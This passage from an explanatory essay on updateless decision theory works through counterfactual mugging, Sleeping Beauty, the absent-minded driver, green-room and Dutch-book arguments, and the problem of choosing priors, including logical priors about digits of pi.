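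Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists generally hold that a fully rational agent never expects learning something to make her worse off. The standard proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, assumes that looking doesn't itself change anything the payoffs depend on. A predictor who responds to what you would do after looking breaks that assumption. Avoiding information may then be a sensible precaution for someone who can't trust her later self. Isaacs and Levinstein take roughly this view of the $1 fee, which they consider less troubling than a case of their own.

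In that case, captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before any torture, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, and otherwise it flashes green. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red as well. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. John sees red. If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, the flashes must be either red then red, which leaves the probability at 0.9, or green then red, which makes it 0.5. His probability of torture is then between 0.5 and 0.9, so an EDT agent in his place pays because paying is evidence that torture is less likely.

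No later decision depends on the payment, so it can't be a precaution. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the figures rest on a disputed view of how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Even if one accepts their figures, the diagnosis from XOR blackmail also applies here. Before any light flashes, the coin is equally likely to have landed either way under both policies. An EDT agent who judged the policies at that point would see that paying only wastes money.

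### The coin has already landed

Most people's first reaction to counterfactual mugging is that the coin has landed and the $10,000 is gone. In every world that the agent still considers possible, paying makes it $100 poorer and does no good to anyone it cares about. Nesov closes off the obvious escape. He stipulates that the coin is deterministic, and that even if physics produces many parallel branches, practically all of them contain the same result. You can't tell yourself that a luckier copy of you is collecting the prize. (Other writers go further and replace the coin with a mathematical fact.)

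UDT is harder to defend here than in the other cases. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is someone who pays, and the one-boxer who sees two full boxes leaves with $1 million. But among people whom Omega asks for $100, those who refuse always leave richer than those who pay. LessWrong writers like to say that rationalists should win, and LessWrong's current wiki entry credits Nesov with observing that one could take this slogan as advice not to pay.

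One commenter on Nesov's post asks you to imagine that Omega is about to tell you it would have given you $10,000, but worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that while both results are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when tails comes up. Another commenter answers that the two results are not equally likely for someone who has seen tails. This objection seems right as far as it goes. The first commenter shows why you should want the disposition beforehand, which CDT agents already accept, but only asserts that you should act on it afterwards.

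Other replies make the case more familiar. According to the wiki entry, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But with repetition, paying now can bring in $10,000 next time, so a CDT agent would pay too. A commenter offers an everyday version, in which a prize company comes to your house with the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you, and it loses. The commenter asks whether you owe Bob $100. Most people would probably pay him back, but other commenters point out that you will keep seeing Bob and want favours from him in future. Bob's purchase also didn't depend on a prediction that you would repay him. Both versions add ordinary reasons to pay, so they don't help UDT.

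A symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging makes a stronger case for paying. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, while people who always refuse get nothing. A causal theorist can still say that, after heads, the $10,000 depends only on what you would have done on tails, so refusing saves you $100 in the world you are in. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the person you would have been as the other player. The symmetrical version answers someone who one-boxes and objects to counterfactual mugging only because the payer never sees any benefit, though it won't persuade a committed two-boxer.

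Commenters also ask about a reversed predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or 31%, after entering the prize as 10 times the payment instead of 100 times.) Defenders of paying respond that you have met Omega and not No-mega, but counting that in Omega's favour means updating on the meeting. A strict UDT agent has to use the probabilities it assigned to the two predictors before it met either of them. It therefore pays only if its prior makes predictors like Omega sufficiently more likely than predictors who reward refusal.

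The argument also applies no matter how high the stakes are. In one commenter's version, Omega asks you to murder 15 people because it would have revealed a secret of enormous value if the coin had landed heads. Another commenter replies that you would have better reason to think you had gone insane than to believe Omega. That is sound practical advice, but it doesn't address what to do if you know you are sane and Omega is telling the truth. In that case, an agent following UDT would comply if the secret were valuable enough by its own utility function.

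### Plans and commitments

Philosophers discussed similar ideas long before LessWrong existed. Edward McClennen's "resolute" chooser makes a plan, updates her beliefs, and carries out the plan even where her updated beliefs favour something else, so if she planned to pay the driver, she pays. She and a UDT agent do the same things in many problems, but they differ in Nesov's case. She learns of Omega's game only after the toss, so she has no plan to carry out. A UDT agent doesn't need one, because it works out after the toss which policy would have been best by its prior.

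David Gauthier argued in 1994 that an agent should stick to a plan only while she can expect to do better by continuing than if she had never adopted it. The hitchhiker passes this test in the city, because without her plan to pay she would have died in the desert. Someone who planned to pay Omega fails it after tails, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never had the plan. Gauthier's condition therefore matches most people's answers to both problems, which suggests that one can accept UDT's verdict on the hitchhiker without accepting its verdict on the coin.

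Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) is closer to UDT. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, you should act on the commitments you would have chosen for yourself when your life began, before anyone had made predictions about you. You need not have actually made those commitments, so the theory also applies to cases you didn't foresee.

A more modest reading of UDT, from 2026, drops the claim that paying is rational. It treats UDT as a theory of commitment, in which you resolve now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to in any future situation. When Omega appears, you pay to keep that resolution, and you can admit that paying is irrational considered on its own. Because the resolution is general, it covers Nesov's case even though you had never heard of the game. In practice the advice is almost the same as UDT's, and a causal theorist can accept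 it because making the resolution causes later predictors to treat you better.

The two readings can give different answers depending on when the resolution is made. A causal theorist's reason for making it covers only later predictions. If Omega studied you last year and you make the resolution today, the resolution can't have caused Omega to expect payment. A UDT agent pays anyway. People can perhaps ignore this difference, since nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail for it to matter. They do have to consider whether they can keep such a resolution when it is expensive, which is a psychological question.

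Another recent proposal classifies decision theories along separate dimensions. One is whether an agent considers the evidential, causal or logical consequences of an option. Another is how its choices at different times fit together, and the updateless agent is one of several types on this dimension. A naive agent decides afresh at each point. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that its later self will do this and plans around it, as the EDT agent does when it pays $1 not to look in the box. A resolute agent keeps to its plan. This division fits the cases well, because an evidential agent that changed only on the second dimension, by choosing policies from its prior, would act as UDT does in all of them. The cases therefore support giving up updating, but they give no reason to prefer logical dependence to evidential dependence.

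A third axis is how the agent scores a gamble, and UDT's usual verdicts assume that it uses expected utility. A cautious agent might instead weight the better outcome of Nesov's gamble by its probability squared, so a quarter instead of a half, and give the remaining weight to the worse outcome. Paying is then worth ¼ × $10,000 − ¾ × $100 = $2,425, so the agent still pays. But it would refuse if the prize were below $300, whereas an agent that maximises expected dollars would pay for any prize above $100. If the prize were $250, the cautious agent would refuse and the other would pay, although both had chosen their policies without updating on the coin.

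## Choosing without knowing which copy or moment you are

When Omega's coin lands tails, an agent can rule out every world in which it landed heads. CDT and UDT agents disagree about whether to do so before choosing, but nobody disputes the resulting probabilities. An agent with self-locating uncertainty may know everything about its world except whether today is Monday or Tuesday, or which of 20 identical copies it is. Unlike UDT, a theory that updates needs a rule for assigning probabilities to these possibilities before it can compare acts, and the rules that philosophers have proposed contradict each other.

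### Sleeping Beauty

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. All wakings look the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

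Elga's answer is 1/3, and David Lewis's is 1/2. Their full sets of probabilities are:

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Elga argues that two pairs of cells should have equal probability. If the coin landed tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so those two cells should be equal. The two Monday cells should also be equal, because the researchers could wait until after the Monday waking to toss the coin. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, she would be considering a fair coin that hadn't been tossed yet, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. Lewis replies that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. He accepts the odd consequence that, on learning it is Monday, she should be 2/3 confident that the untossed coin will land heads.

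Ordinary conditioning can't settle the matter. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, borrows an example from Christopher Meacham of someone who is sure that it is noon and then sees the clock move to 12:01. Her new belief contradicts her old one, and conditioning doesn't say what to do after learning something that had a probability of zero. Briggs therefore splits an agent's beliefs into probabilities for whole worlds and a count, for each world, of the places in it where the agent might be. Beauty's heads world has one such place and her tails world has two. There are then two natural rules:

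- **Halfer rule.** Update the probabilities of whole worlds in the usual way, and ignore the counts. Then divide each world's probability among the places in it.
- **Thirder rule.** Multiply each world's probability by its count, then rescale so that everything adds up to 1.

Neither rule leads to Lewis's 2/3. But the thirder rule has its own odd consequence. If two theories are otherwise equally likely and one contains a million times as many copies of you as the other, the rule makes it a million times more probable.

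The dispute is still open. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, gives heads a probability of 1/2. Being woken today is then evidence against heads, so her probability for heads falls below 1/2 when she wakes. Given two further assumptions about her beliefs in the dream, it falls to exactly 1/3. Ackermans is replying in part to a new defence of Lewis's position by Schwarz (2025).

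### What a UDT agent needs instead

Suppose the researchers offer Beauty a ticket at every waking. It costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She receives the same input each time, so her policy is either always to buy or never to buy. A UDT agent keeps the prior probability of 1/2 for each side of the coin and adds up the payoffs from each policy.

If all her tickets count, she buys one after heads and two after tails, so buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x, and she should buy at any price below 67 cents. If the researchers charge for and honour only one ticket, however often she wakes, buying is worth ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x, and she should pay at most 50 cents. Her prior was the same in both games, though an onlooker might take her for a thirder in the first and a halfer in the second.

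Armstrong (2011) develops this approach into a theory in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He looks for the right decision in problems like Beauty's without calculating self-locating probabilities, and points out that agents who follow different probability rules can make the same decisions. His principles for identical agents don't carry over to agents who differ. For those he uses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. Armstrong calls anthropic decision theory the anthropic version of UDT, so their agreement isn't independent support for either.

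When all the payoffs go into one bank account, the terms of the bet determine how they count. It is harder to say how they count when the copies lead separate lives. A copy might care about the total wealth of all the copies, their average, or only its own, and from the ex ante standpoint no copy is yet "its own". UDT moves this part of the dispute from the probabilities to the utilities, where people can disagree just as strongly.

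### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a problem in which, unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the agent's choices affect one another. It doesn't involve a predictor. A driver is on a road with two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth $0 to him, taking the second gets him home, which is worth $4, and passing both is worth $1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

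If his plan is always to exit he gets $0, and if it is always to continue he gets $1. He can only get home by chance, so suppose that he continues with probability p at each exit. His expected payoff is:

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, so the best p is 2/3, which gives $4/3, or about $1.33. A UDT agent that can randomise calculates this p and uses it at both exits.

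Now suppose that he has adopted this plan, arrives at an exit, and thinks again. On every trip he reaches the first exit, and on two-thirds of trips he reaches the second, so by the thirder rule he is at the first exit with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he is at the first exit, continuing with probability p from now on is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives:

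0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is $1.80, compared with $1.60 if he keeps to the plan. So he departs from the plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. A driver who always uses 1/3 averages only $1. With p at 1/3, he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, and recalculating with that probability gives p = 1/2. The only value of p that recalculating leaves unchanged is 4/9, which averages about $1.19.

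According to Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted a volume to the problem. In that volume, Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) denies that there is any paradox. It accepts that the driver's considerations on the road differ from those he had when planning the trip, but finds no inconsistency in this.

The mistake is in what the driver takes himself to control. At an exit he can decide only what to do at that exit. The other exit has its own moment of decision, and he should take his behaviour there as given. Suppose that he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit:

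| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue now | 2/3 × $1 + 1/3 × $4 = $2 | $1 | $1.60 |
| Exit now | $0 | $4 | $1.60 |

The two acts are equally good, so the driver has no reason to change his plan. Unlike in counterfactual mugging, an agent here can update, compare the causal effects of its acts, and still carry out the best ex ante plan. But once on the road, the driver also has no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability. The plan stands because he already expects to follow it.

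### Green rooms and green marbles

In 2009, Yudkowsky posed a dilemma in which updating seems to lead to a bad choice. An experimenter makes 20 copies of you, puts them to sleep, and flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter asks every copy in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. If their answers differ, something terrible happens.

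If they accept, the copies together receive 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 after heads and 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 after tails. The ex ante value of accepting is:

½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20

You would therefore want your copies to refuse. But then you wake in a green room. By the thirder rule, the probability of heads is now 18/20, and accepting is worth:

0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

Every copy in a green room does the same calculation, so they all accept, and they lose $20 on average. The same problem arises for an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist, so selfishness isn't the cause. For this agent, accepting creates one paperclip after heads and destroys three after tails, and the experimenter destroys five if the copies' answers differ. The expected value of accepting is −1 paperclip before the update and +0.6 after it.

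The loss comes from combining the updated probability with full credit for the outcome. After heads, 18 copies each credit their own decision with the whole $12, whereas after tails only two copies each count the whole loss. If each copy counted only its share of the outcome, accepting would be worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, and they would refuse. The halfer rule also avoids the loss. It treats waking in a green room as no evidence about the coin, because some copy does so whichever way the coin lands. The probability of heads therefore stays at 1/2, and accepting still has an expected loss of $20.

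A commenter called Psy-Kosh answered Yudkowsky with a version without copies. Twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. Each then draws a marble, without looking, from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red, depending on a coin flip. Anyone who draws green gets the same offer as people in the green rooms. The expected values are still −$20 before the draw and $5.60 after it, but the 0.9 probability now comes from ordinary conditioning. Each person knows who she is, and "I drew green" is a fact about the world that is more likely to be true if the bucket is mostly green. Halfers and thirders agree on this probability, so taking the halfer position no longer helps. A UDT agent still refuses the offer, because it uses the prior to evaluate the policy "accept if I draw green".

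Psy-Kosh's version suggests that the green-room problem doesn't depend on copies or self-location. As in Nesov's coin case, the agent's decision determines what happens in worlds that its observation has made unlikely, and a theory that discounts those worlds will lose some of the value available in them.

### Matching the rule to the theory

Halfing avoids the loss in the green rooms and thirding keeps the driver on his plan, so an agent that updates may just need whichever of the two rules suits its decision theory. Briggs uses Dutch books to argue for this in a chapter published in revised form in 2010. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though the agent accepts each one knowing exactly what the arrangement is. Christopher Hitchcock had devised one against Beauty if she is a halfer, and Briggs showed that it works only if she also follows CDT. Briggs then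 added one against thirders who follow EDT.

| Who loses | Coin | Sunday bet | Bet at each waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | Heads | −$15 | +$10, once | −$5 |
| CDT halfer | Tails | +$15 | −$10, twice | −$5 |
| EDT thirder | Heads | +$15 | −$20, once | −$5 |
| EDT thirder | Tails | −$15 | +$5, twice | −$5 |

Each bet also pays about a cent extra whatever happens. When a CDT halfer wakes, she thinks that the bet in front of her is equally likely to win or lose $10. Accepting it won't cause her to accept the same bet on another day, so the extra cent is enough to persuade her. An EDT halfer is certain that she will make the same choice at every waking. For her, accepting means losing $20 after tails, so the bet is worth ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and she refuses.

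In the other Dutch book, the EDT thirder counts the extra tails waking twice. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 because it contains two wakings, and then counts both payouts because she expects to choose the same way each time. Her expected value is 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0, plus the extra cents, so she accepts. A CDT thirder counts only the payout from her current choice, gets 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $5 = −$3.33, and refuses.

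Briggs proves that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are immune to Dutch books of this kind, because both bet at the same odds. A UDT agent that counts every ticket also bets at those odds, so in Beauty's case it wins no more money than either of them.

The driver's problem gives the same matches. An EDT halfer treats his choice of p as applying at both exits, and arriving at an exit doesn't rule out any possible trip. On the road, he therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and chooses p = 2/3. An EDT thirder gives longer trips more weight because they contain more decisions. He maximises 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p) and chooses p of about 0.53, which earns him an average of $1.28. The driver who first arrived at 1/3 had mixed the two theories. He held the probability of being at the first exit fixed, as a causal reasoner would, but applied his new p to both exits, as an evidential reasoner would.

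Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, finds that halfing doesn't always protect an EDT agent from a Dutch book. He uses a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which her situations at different wakings differ but are symmetric, so that what she does in one is evidence of what she would do in the other. Psy-Kosh's marble problem works similarly. If the 20 people share their winnings and follow EDT, and each takes her own choice as evidence of what the others who drew green will do, those who draw green will all accept. If the group had also made a fair bet before the draw that loses $32 on heads and wins $32 on tails, they would lose $20 overall however the coin landed.

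It is debatable whether results like these show what anyone should believe. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that thirding and Lewis-style halfing have their own justification as views about evidence, and that working badly with EDT is no objection to them. If that is right, Beauty's probability for heads and her best policy for buying tickets are separate questions, which is how a UDT agent already treats them. UDT's supporters can therefore accept this defence with little difficulty, though they could no longer cite lost bets to show that anyone's probabilities are mistaken.

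### Policies that are permitted but not chosen

Avoiding a guaranteed loss is a lower standard than following the best policy. Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that a CDT thirder meets the higher standard in games where the total payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each waking, while a CDT halfer sometimes fails to. When the choices interact, as the driver's do, the results are weaker.

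*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the two main results. Both concern problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in such problems a CDT thirder can follow any ex ante optimal policy, in the sense that if she expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her at any point. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a policy passes this test exactly when its ex ante value has no upward slope as the policy shifts towards any single act. Every global or local maximum therefore passes, but a local minimum can pass too, because the slope can also be zero there.

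A small game makes the difference plain. Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens, never remembers the other waking, and presses a left or a right button each time. She gets $20 if she presses left both times, $10 if she presses right both times, and nothing for a mixture. If she presses left with probability p, the ex ante value is 20p² + 10(1 − p)². A CDT thirder can settle on any of three policies:

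- **Always left**, worth $20. If she expects to press left at the other waking, left is better now.
- **Always right**, worth $10. If she expects right, pressing left would lose her the $10.
- **Left with probability 1/3**, worth $6.67. Left and right then look equally good, although no policy has a lower ex ante value.

UDT and EDT with halfing both select "always left". CDT with thirding permits it, but gives an agent that expects to press right no reason to change. In the driver's problem, the expected payoff has one peak and no valleys, so 2/3 is the only policy that CDT with thirding permits. In the paperclip version of the green rooms, however, a CDT agent accepts if she expects the other copies to accept and refuses if she expects them to refuse, because causing a disagreement would destroy five paperclips.

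EDT with halfing also stops being selective once the agent can make different observations. Suppose Beauty sees a red light on Monday and a blue light on Tuesday. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies an EDT agent that changes what it does at one observation while holding fixed its choices at the others. If Beauty reasons this way, she takes her choice under the blue light as given when she sees the red one, and "always right" is stable again. An ex ante optimal policy is always stable for this agent and for a CDT thirder, and the two agents have the same stable policies in games where no observation occurs twice in a single run. UDT1 had this difficulty with the numbered copies, and UDT1.1 avoids it by choosing the answers to both lights together.

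| Pairing | Every choice follows the same observation | Observations differ |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | Permits the best policy, and selects it if payoffs add up across wakings | Permits the best policy |
| CDT with halfing | Can accept a guaranteed loss | Can accept a guaranteed loss |
| EDT with halfing | Selects the best policy | Permits the best policy if choices at other observations count as fixed; can accept a guaranteed loss if one choice is evidence about the others |
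| EDT with thirding | Can accept a guaranteed loss | Can accept a guaranteed loss |

Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy ex ante is NP-hard even in games with a single kind of observation and at most three moves, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Finding a stable policy for the EDT halfer is also NP-hard. The CDT thirder's stable policies are the points where the usual conditions for a maximum hold, so methods that improve a policy in small steps can search for them. An agent with limited computing power might have to settle for one of the CDT thirder's stable policies, whatever decision theory it endorsed.

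### Treating a prediction as a copy

Cooper and colleagues also ask what causal reasoning can achieve when the other parts of the problem aren't copies of the agent. They start from Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have to simulate something very like the agent to predict her choice. The agent can't rule out being that simulation. Suppose she gives this possibility a probability of 1/2. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, and outside it one-boxing costs her $1,000. One-boxing is then better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500, so a CDT agent one-boxes.

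The choice between the thirder and halfer rules matters here too. Suppose a predictor is 75% accurate because it simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. The agent's probability of being in a simulation is 1/3 by the thirder rule and 1/4 by the halfer rule. With the usual $1 million at stake, a CDT agent would one-box under either rule. If the opaque box could hold only $2,500, one-boxing would be worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. A CDT agent using the thirder rule would still one-box, because a third of $2,500 is more than two-thirds of $1,000, but one using the halfer rule would two-box, because a quarter of $2,500 is less than three-quarters of $1,000.

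The same reasoning applies to Nesov's counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicts by simulation, the person it asks for $100 may be a simulation running in the world where the coin landed heads. If the probability of that is 1/2, and the simulated person cares about what the real one receives, then paying has an expected value of $4,950 under CDT, the same as under UDT. The two theories therefore disagree about this case only if the agent is sure that it isn't the simulation.

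Many things depend on an agent's policy without being simulations of it. In the paper's main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This happens to be how Theodora would behave if she simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by the thirder rule Dorothea is in a simulation with probability 6/7. CDT permits her three policies:

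| Dorothea cooperates with probability | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19, the best available |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68, the worst available |

Simulation models fit exactly only when the world's dependence on the agent's policy is a certain kind of polynomial. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to any smooth dependence with a rule called "generalised generalised thirding", which requires no simulations. The rule weights the probability of being some other part of the world by how strongly that part responds to the agent's policy. CDT then again permits exactly the policies that no small change would improve, so the ex ante optimum is always among them.

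A causal theorist may be unwilling to accept the beliefs this rule requires. In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea must give a probability of 5/6 to being Theodora. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves, but Dorothea can read her own name on her cell door and could reasonably disagree. The weights also aren't unique, and to work them out the agent has to know how everything else responds to her policy, which a UDT agent has to know too. "Ex ante optimal" is an evidential standard in these theorems, because a policy's score is what one should expect on learning that the agent follows it. If the predictor read the agent's genes at birth, a CDT agent who was sure she wasn't a simulation would still choose a two-boxing policy at any later time.

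Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit on the method. They require a rule for self-locating beliefs to give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and to treat one's act as making that copy's act more likely. The rule must also give no probability to being in a situation that the prior rules out. Generalised generalised thirding meets both conditions. But if something in the world can respond abruptly to an arbitrarily small change in the agent's probabilities, there are problems in which no rule meeting both conditions makes CDT permit the unique best policy. The positive results also fail if the others' random choices are correlated from one moment to the next, even once their policies are fixed.

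## What refusing to update costs

The problems in the last two sections specify the priors. Omega's coin is fair, the driver in the desert detects lies with 99% accuracy, and everyone agrees how often Beauty wakes. Outside a thought experiment, an agent has to supply its own prior, and a UDT agent keeps judging policies by that prior whatever it later sees.

### Where the best policy flips

In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose prior probability for heads is h values paying at $10,000h − $100(1 − h). This is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or about 1%, so at these stakes UDT recommends refusing only if the coin is heavily biased toward tails.

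The odds on the coin matter more if the agent might instead have met No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. Let p again be the prior probability of No-mega. Paying is better when (1 − p)($10,100h − $100) is greater than $10,000p, so the 33% limit found earlier holds only for a fair coin:

| Prior probability of heads | Paying is best if No-mega's prior probability is below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
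| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 2% | 1% |

Whether the agent should refuse also depends on the size of No-mega's prize. If the coin is fair and No-mega gives refusers $10 million, the agent should refuse whenever p exceeds about 0.05%.

A 2024 LessWrong example illustrates the same point. Suppose an agent's prior gave a one-in-a-thousand chance that it lives in a world run by lizards who reward ordinary updating by giving $10 million to anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. Refusing then has an expected value of 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000, while paying has an expected value of 0.999 × $4,950, or about $4,945. The agent therefore refuses, even if it has lived on Earth for 40 years and never met a lizard. An updating agent would also refuse, but not because of the lizards. A narrower prior would exclude the lizards, but an agent needs a broad prior to find out what kind of world it lives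 in. So a UDT agent pays in counterfactual mugging only if its prior doesn't include possibilities that give refusing a higher expected value than paying.

In another case from the same year, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. Judged by the prior, each week's payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent never stops paying. After two years it has paid $10,400 because of what Omega would have done if the coin had landed heads, though it has known all along that the coin landed tails.

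LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited by the researcher Abram Demski in May 2026, says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn". It says "in some senses" because a UDT agent drawing balls from an urn makes the same forecasts as anyone else. But the agent never stops giving up money for gains in worlds it has ruled out, as long as something in those worlds responds to what it does in this one.

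### Whose prior, and from when?

Dai's program S has a prior because its programmer wrote one into it. People don't have anything like that. A person could use the beliefs she held on the day she adopted UDT, but then what UDT requires would depend on when she adopted it. She must pay after tails if she adopted it a minute before Omega's toss, but refuse if she adopted it a minute after seeing tails, because she then starts with a prior in which heads has zero probability.

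Going further back doesn't obviously help. The usual argument for acting on an earlier standpoint is that the agent would have wanted to bind itself then. That argument applies equally to every earlier moment, back to the agent's first beliefs, which were also its least informed. It is hard to see why the agent should act on those beliefs rather than on everything it has learned since, unless one already thinks that consistency over time matters more than being right.

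In the discussion under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai says he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, answers that the choice has to be subjective. An agent does better in the universes its prior favours, so no prior is best in all of them. This is also true of updating agents, but their disagreements tend to shrink as they see the same evidence. Two UDT agents with different priors can watch the same coin land tails and never agree about whether to pay.

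### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Nesov followed his original puzzle with one in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. Omega looks up the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If the digit is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for the $100.

Someone who hasn't worked out the digit might reasonably give each case a probability of ½, which gives a policy of paying an expected value of $4,950. Then she calculates the digit and gets 8. If she updates on this result, she refuses to pay, and by her earlier beliefs she has given up an expected $4,950. She would have paid a good deal beforehand to be kept from doing the calculation. UDT was supposed to remove this dynamic inconsistency, but it returns when the agent updates on her own calculations.

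If she doesn't update, she pays $100 for the sake of a case that is arithmetically impossible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a LessWrong post on this dilemma, points out that she would then have to keep paying even when the fact has become as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. Dai asked Nesov whether he would also pay if Omega had used the 10,000th positive integer instead of the digit, or the number 0. Nesov was willing in principle to extend the idea that far, though it is hard to say what an agent would do if 0 were odd.

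The agent also needs a probability that the digit was odd, and ordinary probability theory doesn't give ½. It requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them, so it assigns probability 1 to the digit being 8 even before she calculates anything. She therefore needs a separate "logical prior", a set of weights on mathematical statements, including false ones.

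*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes one attempt to build a logical prior at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The approach gives every complete theory, consistent or not, a "quality", the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A statement gets the quality of the highest-quality theory that contains it. The attempt ran into trouble when Omega had to evaluate "if a digit of pi was different, the agent would do such-and-such".

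A later method called logical induction produces sensible probabilities for unproved statements and revises them as the reasoner thinks for longer. But it yields a series of belief states, and an agent using it still has to choose which date's beliefs to treat as its prior.

The trouble with Omega's side of the puzzle is easiest to see with the next digit, which is 5. Omega now has to decide whether to pay you, which depends on what you would have done if the digit had been even. Suppose your program works out the digit for itself and hands over $100 only if it is odd. Omega could run that program as it stands. Or it could do what Nesov suggested, which is to edit the program so that the question "is the digit odd?" comes back "no", and run the result. An agent that gives each parity a probability of ½ would value the two policies as follows:

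| Omega's method | Always pay | Work out the digit and pay only if it is odd |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program unchanged | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Edit the answer, then run it | $4,950 | $0 |

If Omega runs the agent's program unedited, an agent that calculates the digit collects $10,000 when it is odd and keeps its $100 when it is even, so it loses nothing by updating on mathematics. An updating agent therefore does worse only if Omega edits the program, and Dai objected that no edit is objectively right, since the result depends on how Omega is written. An ordinary coin doesn't have this problem, because Omega can show the agent's program a coin that landed the other way and observe how it responds.

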